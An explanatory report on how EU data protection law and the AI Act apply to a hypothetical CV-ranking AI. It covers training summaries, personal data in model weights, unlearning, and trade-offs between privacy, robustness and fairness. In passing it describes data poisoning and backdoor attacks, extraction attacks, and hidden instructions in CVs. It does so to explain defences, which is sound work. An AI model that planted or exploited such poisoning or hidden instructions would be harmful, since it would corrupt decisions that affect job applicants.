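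Article 53(1)(d) also requires suppliers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Commission's AI Office published a template for this summary on 24 July 2025. Its first section identifies the supplier, the model and the general types of data. The second lists sources, including public and private data sets, scraped websites, data from users and synthetic data. The third covers how the supplier respected copyright holders' refusals to let others mine their work, and how it removed illegal content.

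The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce rights such as copyright and data protection. It should be comprehensive without being technically detailed, and the template allows for trade secrets. For scraped websites, most suppliers have to list only the top 10% of domains by amount of content, so the owner of a small site often can't tell whether a model was trained on it.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search had found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major supplier, although many major suppliers had released updated models since the template appeared. The duty to publish a summary had applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Suppliers of models already on the market when the duty began have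 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Blankvoort and colleagues also criticise the lack of official guidance on judging whether a summary is good enough. They propose 242 checks, which cover the information in a summary and whether people can find and act on it. Without such checks, a supplier could fill in every field with statements too vague to help a copyright holder.

Even an excellent summary would be of limited use to the ranking firm. It might show that the model was trained on a large collection of websites, but not how many German nursing CVs the collection included or how accurate those CVs were. The firm could ask the supplier, but it would learn more by testing the finished system on CVs from each group of applicants it intends to rank.

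## When does data protection law apply to a model, and what does it demand?

The GDPR applies whenever an organisation processes personal data, and processing includes almost anything it does with the data. The ranking firm processes personal data when it collects old CVs from employers, when it trains a model on them and when the finished product scores a new applicant. Each time, it needs a legal basis, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest.

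Lawyers disagree about whether the trained model, a file of weights, itself contains personal data. If it does, the GDPR also covers storing, copying and selling the file, and former applicants can ask the firm to erase their details from it.

### Does a model contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data. A model splits a name like "Maria Keller" into fragments and learns numbers that describe how fragments relate to one another across all its training text. On this view, none of those numbers refers to Maria Keller in the way a customer number would. Even if the model outputs her phone number, that doesn't prove the weights contained it, because language models also produce correct text by coincidence. The GDPR would still cover the training data, the users' inputs and the system's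 outputs. But Keller couldn't demand that her data be erased from the weights, and unlawful training by a supplier wouldn't make it unlawful for an employer to use the model.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, took a different view five months later. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that a model usually contains no separate records, but points out that personal data can remain "absorbed" in its weights. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

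- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
- that queries could produce such data, whether or not anyone intended it

The assessment must consider all the means that the firm or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. These depend on cost, time, the available technology and who might get hold of the model, including people who aren't supposed to have it.

Experiments on memorisation support the EDPB's position. Cooper and colleagues used a novel published after training to show that a model almost never reproduces a long passage exactly by chance. Hamburg's argument is stronger for a model that has learned only general patterns, but the EDPB accepts that such a model may be anonymous.

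Because the test applies to every person, a low average rate of leakage isn't enough. If one CV in 20,000 is easy to extract, the model isn't anonymous. Passing a set of tests doesn't settle the matter either, since the EDPB treats resistance to known attacks as evidence about those attacks only. The EDPB also expects documents, including a threat model, the steps taken to limit personal data in training, and reports of who tested the model and how. Without adequate evidence, an authority may conclude that the firm has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data.

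The ranking firm fine-tunes its model on CVs, and researchers have found some of the worst leaks in models fine-tuned on personal data. Unless the firm uses differential privacy or something equally strong, it should assume that its model contains personal data. The EDPB's opinion guides data protection authorities but doesn't bind the courts, so a judge could still accept the Hamburg authority's view that language models don't store personal data.

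### Identifiable to whom?

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, which complicates the question of when data protection law applies to a model. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the key linking codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their data.

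The Court held that such pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the authors, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the SRB could identify the authors, so it had to inform them when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could later identify them.

The case didn't involve AI, but the same reasoning could apply to model weights. The ranking firm has the original CVs, which make it much easier to recognise whatever the model has retained, while an employer that sees only scores may have no way to identify a past applicant. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, a position paper by a network of digital rights groups, warns against reading the ruling broadly, because it depended on strict limits on access to the data. The warning is especially apt for language models, because an employer doesn't need a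 key to identify someone if the model outputs their full name and phone number.

### Relying on a legitimate interest

The firm's past applicants probably never consented to their data being used for training, and the firm would struggle to contact all of them now. It will therefore want to rely on legitimate interest, for which the EDPB sets out three steps.

The interest must be lawful, precise and real. "Improving our AI" is too vague, but "training a model to rank applicants for office and sales jobs" would probably be precise enough.

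The processing must also be necessary, which it isn't if the firm could achieve the same result with anonymous data. The firm should also ask how many CVs it needs. If a model trained on 8,000 CVs ranks as well as one trained on 20,000, the other 12,000 are hard to justify.

The firm is most likely to fail at the last step, which weighs its interest against the applicants' interests. Someone who applied for a sales job in 2016 would hardly have expected a software company to train a product on her CV. A paragraph in a privacy policy doesn't by itself create that expectation. The EDPB also gives the pre-selection of job applications as an example of AI that may harm people's right to work.

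The firm can improve its position with safeguards that go beyond its legal duties. For example, it could let applicants opt out without giving a reason, wait a few months between collecting the CVs and using them, or replace names with invented ones. Measures the GDPR already requires don't count.

Passing the balancing test isn't enough to process special categories of personal data, such as data on health or trade union membership. The GDPR prohibits processing these unless one of a few exceptions applies, and legitimate interest isn't among them. According to a 2023 Court of Justice ruling that the EDPB cites, the prohibition covers an entire mixed data set if it contains even one sensitive item and nobody could separate the items when they were collected. Many CVs mention a disability or a religious charity, so the firm should get employers to remove such details before sending the files.

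### If the training was unlawful

An authority can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully, restrict its processing or order it to erase some of the data. If these measures aren't enough, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole data set or the model, as long as this is proportionate. Whether anyone may go on using the model depends on whether it still contains personal data and on who is using it.

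If the ranking firm trained its model unlawfully and the model contains personal data, the EDPB wants authorities to judge case by case whether the firm's later use of the model is also unlawful. If the firm relies on legitimate interest for that use, the earlier breach counts against it.

An employer that runs the model on its own servers has to check appropriately how the firm trained it. The employer should ask where the CVs came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The firm's declaration of conformity under the AI Act has to state that the system complies with data protection law, but the EDPB doesn't treat the declaration as conclusive.

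If a firm trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the unlawful training doesn't affect it. An authority can still punish the firm for the training. This gives developers a good reason to invest in strong privacy protection, but also some temptation to claim anonymity too readily.

### From purpose to access

Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation may reuse data only for purposes compatible with the original one, unless it has consent or a specific law allows the reuse. Employers collected the CVs to fill vacancies, and training a commercial product is a different purpose. Whether it is compatible depends on how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect applicants and what safeguards exist. Passing the CVs to the firm is also processing, so the employers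 need to establish that the reuse is allowed before they send anything.

Data minimisation limits which data the firm may use, even for a lawful purpose. The firm could train one version of the model with applicants' home addresses and another without them. If the rankings are equally accurate, the firm has no reason to keep the addresses.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk and, unlike Article 15 of the AI Act, expressly lets an organisation take account of cost. If a model's weights contain personal data, their theft is a data breach. The organisation must report it to the data protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

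A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis that an organisation must complete before any processing that is likely to be high-risk. It describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people and sets out measures to address those risks. The GDPR specifically requires one for extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them. The employer will normally need an assessment for its use of the ranking, and the firm should do one for training. If the risk remains high despite the planned measures, they must consult the authority before processing begins.

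The AI Act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, but only from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses the software to rank nurses would need one, while a private retailer using the same software would not. The assessment covers how long and how often the hospital will use the system, which groups it could harm, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The hospital can build on its data protection assessment, but has to consider other rights too, such as equal treatment.

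Applicants also have a right of access. The firm can give Maria Keller a copy of her CV, its label and her scores, but it can't list everything the weights contain about her. If someone used software alone to make an important decision about her, she can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In February 2025, in a case about a credit check for a mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice held that the organisation has to explain in understandable terms how it used the person's data to reach the result, and that a complex formula isn't enough.

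An employer can't necessarily avoid this duty by having a recruiter click "approve". In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision because lenders relied on it heavily. A ranking of applicants could count as one too if recruiters never look beyond the top 20 names.

### Why erasure is hard after training

People can have their data erased in several situations, for example when an organisation no longer needs them or processed them unlawfully. The organisation normally has a month to respond to a request. The firm can easily delete Keller's CV from its database, but removing the CV's influence on the model is difficult.

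Suppose a company publishes the average salary of 100 employees, €40,000, and one who earns €60,000 asks to be removed from it. The company subtracts her salary from the total, divides by 99 and gets €39,798. No such formula exists for removing one person's data from a neural network. Each batch of CVs slightly changes most of the weights, and each change depends on the weights produced by all the earlier batches, so leaving out Keller's CV would have slightly changed every later step.

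The most reliable solution is to delete the CV and retrain the model. If fine-tuning takes a day, the firm can collect erasure requests and retrain once a month, though it has to repeat its tests each time. The supplier of the underlying language model can't do this, because a full training run costs far too much.

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a form of retraining that takes less computation in 2019. The firm could divide its 20,000 CVs into ten groups, train a separate model on each and combine their scores. One erasure request would require retraining on only about 2,000 CVs. The reduction shrinks as requests accumulate, since ten requests from random applicants would affect six or seven of the ten groups on average. Each model would also be trained on only about 20 of the 200 applicants with certificates from outside the EU, which could make those applicants' scores even less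 reliable.

Retraining a model to erase a record can also make that record easier to extract. Xiaoyu Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker with access to the model from before and after retraining can compare the two versions, which doubled the success rate of extraction in some of their tests. The firm should therefore withdraw the old version, although it can't recall copies that someone has already made.

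### Does machine unlearning remove the information?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. A common method trains the model further to do badly on the text it should forget while keeping its performance on other text. This takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, but several tests suggest that it often hides information instead of removing it.

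In a paper presented in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested how compression affects models that have undergone unlearning. Companies routinely compress models by storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the full models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After compression to four bits per weight, they retained 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often undid the change, just as 0.43 and 0.41 both round to 0.4.

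In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts that the models should have forgotten, then tested them on other facts that nobody could work out from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Fine-tuning couldn't have taught them the other facts, so the information must still have been in the weights.

A more promising method, published in 2025 by Bruce Lee and colleagues, comes closer to retraining. They first unlearned the unwanted material, then damaged the weights with random noise and trained the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. The result was about as resistant to recovery as a model trained without the unwanted data, and took 60 to 80% of the computation. But they were mostly removing skills and areas of knowledge, so the result may not hold for one person's phone number. The ranking firm can fine-tune again,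 so saving a fifth or more of the computation isn't worth that uncertainty.

An output filter blocks certain text before users see it, without changing the weights. The firm could set one up within hours of a complaint. To recognise Keller's phone number, the firm has to keep the number or a code derived from it. The filter may still miss the number if the model writes it in words, and it gives no protection against a thief who has the weights. The EDPB recognises both filters and unlearning as safeguards that can help with the balancing test, but doesn't say that either one satisfies a request for erasure. It would be sensible to filter at once and remove the CV at the next retraining.

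### Three cases

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. The authority found, among other breaches, that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed people. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

A German consumer organisation tried to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to block the training, accepting that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. Meta had announced its plans, let users object and removed some identifying details. The court decided in urgent proceedings, after only a preliminary examination. The ranking firm's position is also weaker than Meta's, because applicants didn't publish their CVs and may never have heard of the firm.

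The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million in September 2024. The American company had collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and turned them into codes for facial recognition. According to the authority, Clearview could no longer appeal because it hadn't filed an objection. The fine may be hard to collect, since the company has no office in the EU.

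### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The Commission proposed changing the GDPR on 19 November 2025, in a Digital Omnibus separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. As of December 2026, it is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position and that Parliament expects to agree its own in February. Negotiations on a final text can start only after that.

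| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Excludes pseudonymised data for an organisation that can't identify the people | Unchanged, but a new article treats pseudonymised data as non-personal for third parties that can't identify the people |
| Developing and running AI | May rely on legitimate interest (Article 88c) | May rely on legitimate interest (Article 88bis) |
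| Right to object | Unconditional | The existing right, which an organisation can override on compelling grounds |
| Sensitive data left in training sets | Erase, or protect if erasure would take disproportionate effort | Only for incidental leftovers; erase, or keep out of outputs and away from third parties if erasure isn't technically possible |

The EDPB and the EDPS supported the AI clause in February on condition that it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described an April 2026 draft in which the member states rejected the clause, but the October position restored it.

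Supporters mainly want legal certainty. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, argues that doubts about legitimate interest have held back European AI development, and that the clause would confirm that consent is not the only basis for large-scale training. However, some authorities already accept that consent is not the only basis. CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests*, guidance from the French regulator, describes legitimate interest as often suitable for private developers, provided they meet its conditions and have sufficient safeguards.

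The Austrian privacy group noyb, the most forceful opponent, claims in *AI* that the Council's text would make processing for AI automatically lawful and put companies' profits above people's rights. That goes too far, because the clause refers to the existing rules on legitimate interest. Those rules include a balancing test, which would remain, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*. noyb is more convincing when it says that the safeguards the Council mentions already apply to all processing, so the clause adds little protection.

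EDRi argues more carefully that companies and authorities could read a special article on AI as a presumption in favour of training, even if the formal test stays the same. It also expects the right to object to become largely theoretical, since people often don't know whether a model was trained on their data. Latvia also objected, in comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), that rules for AI alone undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike.

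The clause would probably change less for the ranking firm than either side suggests. The firm could cite it to support relying on legitimate interest, but would still have to explain why applicants from 2016 should have expected their data to be used for training. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) likewise concludes that the clause leaves the balancing test, the hardest part, in place.

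The rules on pseudonymised data could matter more. If employers replaced names with codes and kept the key, the firm might be able to treat the CVs as non-personal, but only if it couldn't identify anyone. A CV that lists every employer and date is often enough to find its author online. Under the Council's text, the GDPR would also continue to apply to a company that processes data on someone else's behalf, as the firm does when it ranks applicants for an employer.

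Opposition has continued since the Council's vote. On 19 November 2026 a broad coalition urged EU legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). Parliament could still change or remove the AI clause, so the firm shouldn't base its training plans on it.

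## Where do robustness, security, privacy and data quality help or hinder one another?

The ranking firm can't deal with its duties one by one, because a measure that improves one property often changes another. Sometimes the side effect is welcome. Removing duplicate CVs makes personal details harder to extract, and it also stops copies of one CV from appearing in both the training and the test data. Other measures conflict. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed research on such side effects and suggested that memorisation and overfitting lie behind them. (An overfitted model does much better on its training examples than on new ones.)

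### Training against attacks can expose the training data

Adversarial training uses only the training records, so it makes a model more stable on those records than on new ones. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) explains that the model therefore depends more on which records it was trained on, and that an attacker can use the difference in stability to work out whose records were in the training data.

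*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) measured how defending image classifiers against such attacks affects membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a picture was in the training data. One adversarially trained classifier withstood attacks on 96% of its training pictures but only 47% of its test pictures. Membership inference against it was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 57.4% for an ordinary classifier and 50% for guessing. Training the classifier to withstand larger changes to the pictures made membership inference more accurate. All six defences tested increased its accuracy, including three that come with proofs of robustness. These figures are averages, so they don't show how confidently an attacker could identify any one person in the training data.

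Later work found a similar pattern with a different attack, in which someone who has a face recognition model's weights reconstructs the faces it has learned. Several recent privacy defences seemed to prevent this without making models easier to fool. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed the attack's loss function and took larger steps. These changes raised the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the right person from 10.5% to 69.2% against one defence.

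Smith and colleagues then used a formula from earlier work to predict each model's leakage from its accuracy with and without adversarial attacks. With the standard attack, the fit was poor (0.32, where 1 would be perfect). With the stronger attacks and a second classifier to judge the faces, the fit rose to 0.74. The models had seemed to avoid the trade-off largely because the tests were weak. A face recognition model has a separate category for each person, but a ranking model doesn't have one for each applicant, so the result gives the firm reason for concern but doesn't estimate its risk.

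One compromise is to apply adversarial training to only part of the data. When Song and colleagues used altered versions of only half the training pictures, the success rate of membership inference fell from 75.7% to 67.2%, while accuracy under attack fell only from 46.6% to 43.2%. *DeMem* (2024) instead reduces memorisation during adversarial training, and reports better privacy without loss of robustness on two image collections. The ranking firm has a simpler option for hidden instructions. It can use invented CVs, which contain nobody's personal data, to teach the model to ignore such instructions.

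### Private training can cost small groups more

Records from a small group tend to have larger gradients because the model has learned less about them, and the clipping in differentially private training therefore removes more of each gradient. Each batch also contains few of these records, so their combined gradients are less able to outweigh the added noise.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) demonstrated this impact with handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. Without clipping or noise, the average gradient for the 8s started at a length of 12, while the average gradients for the common digits were below 3. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of 1 would reduce a gradient of length 12 to a twelfth of its size, but one of length 3 only to a third.

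| Training | Accuracy on 8s (rare) | Accuracy on 2s (common) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Private, with an epsilon of 6.2 | 77% | 98% |

Clipping without noise still gave 93% accuracy on the 8s, so most of the accuracy loss came from combining clipping with noise. The 8s made up 0.9% of the training data, a share similar to the 1% of the ranking firm's records that belong to applicants with certificates from outside the EU.

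Later studies found a less regular pattern. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, trained models on six data sets with an epsilon of 5. Overall accuracy fell on all six, but the accuracy gap between the groups they compared widened on only four. On a data set for predicting whether people had a job, the accuracy gap between people with and without vision difficulties didn't widen, but the gap in their error rates did, so a firm that compared only accuracy would have missed this change.

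Choosing training settings specifically for private training narrowed the accuracy gap on three data sets but improved none of the fairness measures on the employment data. Each trial of new settings uses the personal data again, so the privacy budget has to cover the trials as well as the final run.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, explain this theoretically for a simple kind of network. Their upper limit on the error that privacy noise adds for a group is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data, so halving the share doubles the limit. Starting from a model trained on public data doesn't reliably solve the problem, because it helps less the more the private data differ from the public data. For example, the firm's downloaded model may have been trained on billions of web pages but few CVs with Vietnamese school certificates.

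Xu and Chen also found that the noise causes a model to learn irrelevant features, which makes it easier to fool with adversarial examples. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites two studies in which private training made models more vulnerable, but also one that found private models can be robust. The firm should therefore repeat both its accuracy tests and its tests against adversarial examples after switching to private training.

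Some differentially private training methods adjust the clipping limit to follow the typical gradient. As the model learns the common cases, their gradients shrink and the limit falls, so the larger gradients from rare cases are clipped more. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a minimum for the limit, which improved accuracy for the worst-performing class. A higher limit requires more noise for the same epsilon, so developers can't raise the minimum freely.

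### Private training limits poisoning

Differential privacy limits the effect of any one record, including a false one. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) derives from this a limit on the effect of poisoning. If δ is zero, changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Applying this bound once for each changed record shows that an attacker who changes k records can multiply the probability by at most e^(kε).

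Suppose epsilon is 0.5, and training on honest records has a 1% chance of producing a model that gives top scores to CVs mentioning an invented award. False records could raise that chance as follows:

| False records | Largest factor | Largest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 8 | 55 | 55% |
| 10 | 148 | 99% |

(The last figure comes from applying the limit to the opposite outcome, since a factor of 148 alone would allow more than 100%.) The guarantee helps against a handful of false records but is useless against ten. Keeping the factor at 7.4 against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would require an epsilon of 0.008. Real attacks may achieve less than the limit allows, as Ma and colleagues' attacks did. A delta above zero weakens the guarantee further.

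The firm could apply the guarantee to each customer instead of each record. Then k would count dishonest employers, no matter how many records each one submits. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) derives limits of this kind. But the firm has only 64 customers, and noise strong enough to hide any one of them would probably ruin the ranking.

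Splitting the data among separate models, which the firm might do anyway to make erasure easier, also limits poisoning. If ten models vote on whether to invite an applicant and the result is eight to two, an attacker has to corrupt at least three models just to force a tie. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) points out that differential privacy protects an overall measure such as accuracy, whereas methods of this kind protect individual predictions. Protecting individual predictions matters more to an applicant, but splitting the data means each model learns from even fewer members of small groups.

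*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines randomness in training with noise on inputs to prove that limited changes to both the training data and the input can't alter a prediction. The experiments used small images, and the proof would be hard to apply to CVs, where a backdoor trigger can be any phrase.

### Hiding updates also hides poisoned ones

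In federated learning, secure aggregation hides each customer's update to protect the CVs used to compute it. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues warned in 2018 that this also makes a malicious update harder to find.

Suppose 63 honest employers each change a weight by 0.01, and a dishonest one changes it by 0.64. If the firm could see every update, it would spot the dishonest employer immediately. With secure aggregation, it sees only the total, which is 1.27 where it might have expected 0.64. It can't tell who caused the difference, or whether the month's CVs were just unusual.

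Some cryptographic methods let each employer prove that its update is below a size limit without revealing the update. With a limit of 0.02, the dishonest employer could raise the total only to 0.65, though it could keep pushing in the same direction for many rounds. The firm could also add up the updates in eight groups of eight, compare the totals and exclude a suspicious group, but each employer's update would be hidden among only eight.

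### Testing for bias needs sensitive data

To find out whether the software disadvantages an ethnic minority, the firm has to know which applicants belong to it. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Union inserted in July 2026, makes an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing such data, as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. The firm can already use this exception, because the article belongs to a chapter that already applies. The provider has to meet six conditions:

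- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
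- The provider's GDPR records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data were not enough.

The provider still needs an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR. Age and sex are not special categories, so the firm can test for bias against older applicants or women without relying on Article 4a.

The first condition requires the firm to try less intrusive tests. It could submit the same CV under a German and a Turkish name and compare the scores. That would show whether the software reacts to names, but not whether real applicants of Turkish origin get lower scores for other reasons, such as the schools they attended. If the firm writes down this limitation, it has a good argument for using real data.

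Article 4a also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, and the bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. This part of the article doesn't require anyone to test for bias.

According to ztfr.eu, the EDPB and the EDPS feared that the extension would spread a narrow exception to a very broad range of systems and replace strict necessity with a looser balancing of interests. The final text requires strict necessity throughout, which largely answers the second concern. The concern about breadth is harder to dismiss, because Article 4a doesn't require organisations to notify an authority before they start. Supporters reply that bias also occurs outside high-risk systems and that deployers often see its effects more clearly than providers.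 An employer, for example, knows whom it hired, while the software firm may know only the candidates' scores.

Two of the conditions could also make good testing harder. Read literally, the ban on access by others would prevent an employer from sending applicants' ethnic origin to the firm, and perhaps from showing it to an outside auditor. The employer could run the test itself and share only totals, as long as the groups are too large for the totals to identify anyone. The duty to delete means the firm can't repeat the same test on its next model, so it would have to collect new data or rely on the old totals.

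### Keeping logs and deleting data

When the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027, Article 12 of the AI Act will require the ranking system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers have a similar duty.

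The GDPR sets no fixed period but lets an organisation keep data that identify people only for as long as its purpose requires. An applicant who asks for erasure after three months usually can't make the firm delete a log that the AI Act requires it to keep, because the GDPR exempts data needed for a legal obligation. After six months, the firm needs its own reason for keeping the log.

Keeping logs for six months is roughly enough for disputes with applicants in Germany, where someone alleging discrimination generally has two months to claim compensation and then three months to sue. It may not be enough for investigating a security breach. If an intruder entered the firm's network in March and staff noticed in November, the logs would go back only to May and would not show the break-in.

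The firm could resolve most of this conflict by keeping two logs. A security log would record which staff account or program opened which file and when. It would contain little about applicants, so the firm could justify keeping it for perhaps 18 months. A ranking log would contain the date, the model version, the score, a code in place of the applicant's name, and whether the PDF reader had found hidden text. The firm would delete the ranking log after about six months unless there was a dispute.

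Without the CV's text, the firm can't replay an attack from the ranking log. It therefore needs a procedure for preserving the relevant CVs as soon as someone suspects an incident. The code also remains personal data as long as the firm can link it to an applicant.

### How few records are enough?

The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary. If 8,000 of the firm's 20,000 CVs give the same average accuracy as all of them, the principle seems to require deleting the rest.

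If the firm picked the 8,000 records at random, only about 80 would come from applicants with certificates from outside the EU. A test set with a tenth of the records would contain about eight of these applicants, and on average fewer than one of them would be suitable.

The firm would do better to keep all 1,600 records with certificates from outside Germany and cut the German ones from 18,400 to 6,400, for the same total of 8,000. It might even have to collect more records from outside the EU while deleting German ones, because testing alone requires about 620 non-EU records. Adequate data must be representative, so the AI Act gives the firm a reason to keep these records, but not to keep everything. When it reports average accuracy, the firm must weight the groups by their shares of real applicants.

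The same reasoning applies to the details in each record. If the firm deleted the country of every certificate, it could no longer check whether the data were representative. It could instead replace the country with one of three regions, which is enough for the check and reveals less about each person.

### Justifying a choice in writing

Suppose the firm has collected enough test records to include 62 suitable applicants with certificates from outside the EU. It compares three versions of its model. The second column shows the share of people in the training data whom an attacker can identify at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

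| Version | Members identified | Suitable applicants missed, Germany | Suitable applicants missed, outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary training | 30% | 37 of 184 (20%) | 14 of 62 (23%) |
| B: private, epsilon of 8 | 2% | 41 of 184 (22%) | 20 of 62 (32%) |
| C: private, epsilon of 2 | 0.5% | 46 of 184 (25%) | 29 of 62 (47%) |

Better privacy makes the ranking worse, particularly for the smaller group. Owotogbe and colleagues note that such trade-offs complicate an audit, because a change that improves one property may worsen another that also matters for approval. The AI Act calls for an appropriate balance between its requirements but doesn't specify how many missed applicants are acceptable for a given gain in privacy, so the firm has to decide and explain its decision. It should set its limits before seeing the results, because it could otherwise adjust them to suit the version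 it prefers.

Version B with extra human review is a defensible choice. In a pool of 400 applicants, about 24 would have certificates from outside the EU, and a recruiter could read their CVs in two hours. The firm's note might say:

> We chose version B over version A because an attacker could identify 30% of the people in version A's training data, and our limit is 5%. We rejected version C because it missed nine more of the 62 suitable applicants from outside the EU than version B did, and reduced identification by only 1.5 percentage points. Version B missed six more of these applicants than version A. With so few people, the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 19 percentage points. Employers must therefore have a recruiter read every CV with a certificate from outside the EU before seeing its score. We tested all three versions against hidden text and found no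 meaningful difference. The head of data will repeat the comparison when we have 600 more records from this group, when we retrain the model, or if a new attack identifies more than 5% of the people in the training data.

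## Who checks compliance, and against which standards?

Nobody outside the ranking firm has to read that note before the software goes on sale. For most high-risk systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and public authorities may examine the product afterwards.

### Three routes to the market

Article 43 of the AI Act provides three routes:

| Route | Systems | Who assesses them |
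|---|---|---|
| Internal control | CV ranking, credit scoring and all other Annex III uses except biometrics; also biometric systems whose provider has applied harmonised standards | The provider |
| Notified body | Other biometric systems, such as face recognition | An authorised independent organisation |
| Product procedure | AI in medical devices, lifts and other Annex I products | Whoever the law on that product specifies, often a notified body |

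Under internal control, the ranking firm itself checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that its technical documentation shows the software meets the requirements, including Articles 10 and 15, and that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. The firm then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. It has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. An employer can take the CE marking as the provider's own assurance about the software, but not as evidence that anyone else has tested it.

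According to Recital 125 of the Act, it made sense to limit the role of professional certifiers at first because their experience was mainly in product safety. That is a fair reason for starting slowly, but it means the firm chooses the metric, sets the threshold and judges the result. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to recruitment.

The lack of standards makes outside assessment more likely for other providers. A face recognition company could choose internal control by applying standards, but the standards it needs don't exist yet. Some product laws also let a manufacturer avoid assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it also applies standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements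 for high-risk systems. No complete set exists yet, though these manufacturers have until August 2028 to comply.

Notified bodies need authorisation for the type of AI they assess as well as for the product. The amendments list separate codes for image-processing systems, generative AI and emerging technologies such as agents. Bodies already authorised under the product laws may assess AI in those products for now if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

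### One standard, for one article

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for AI standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that they adopted the first standard on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

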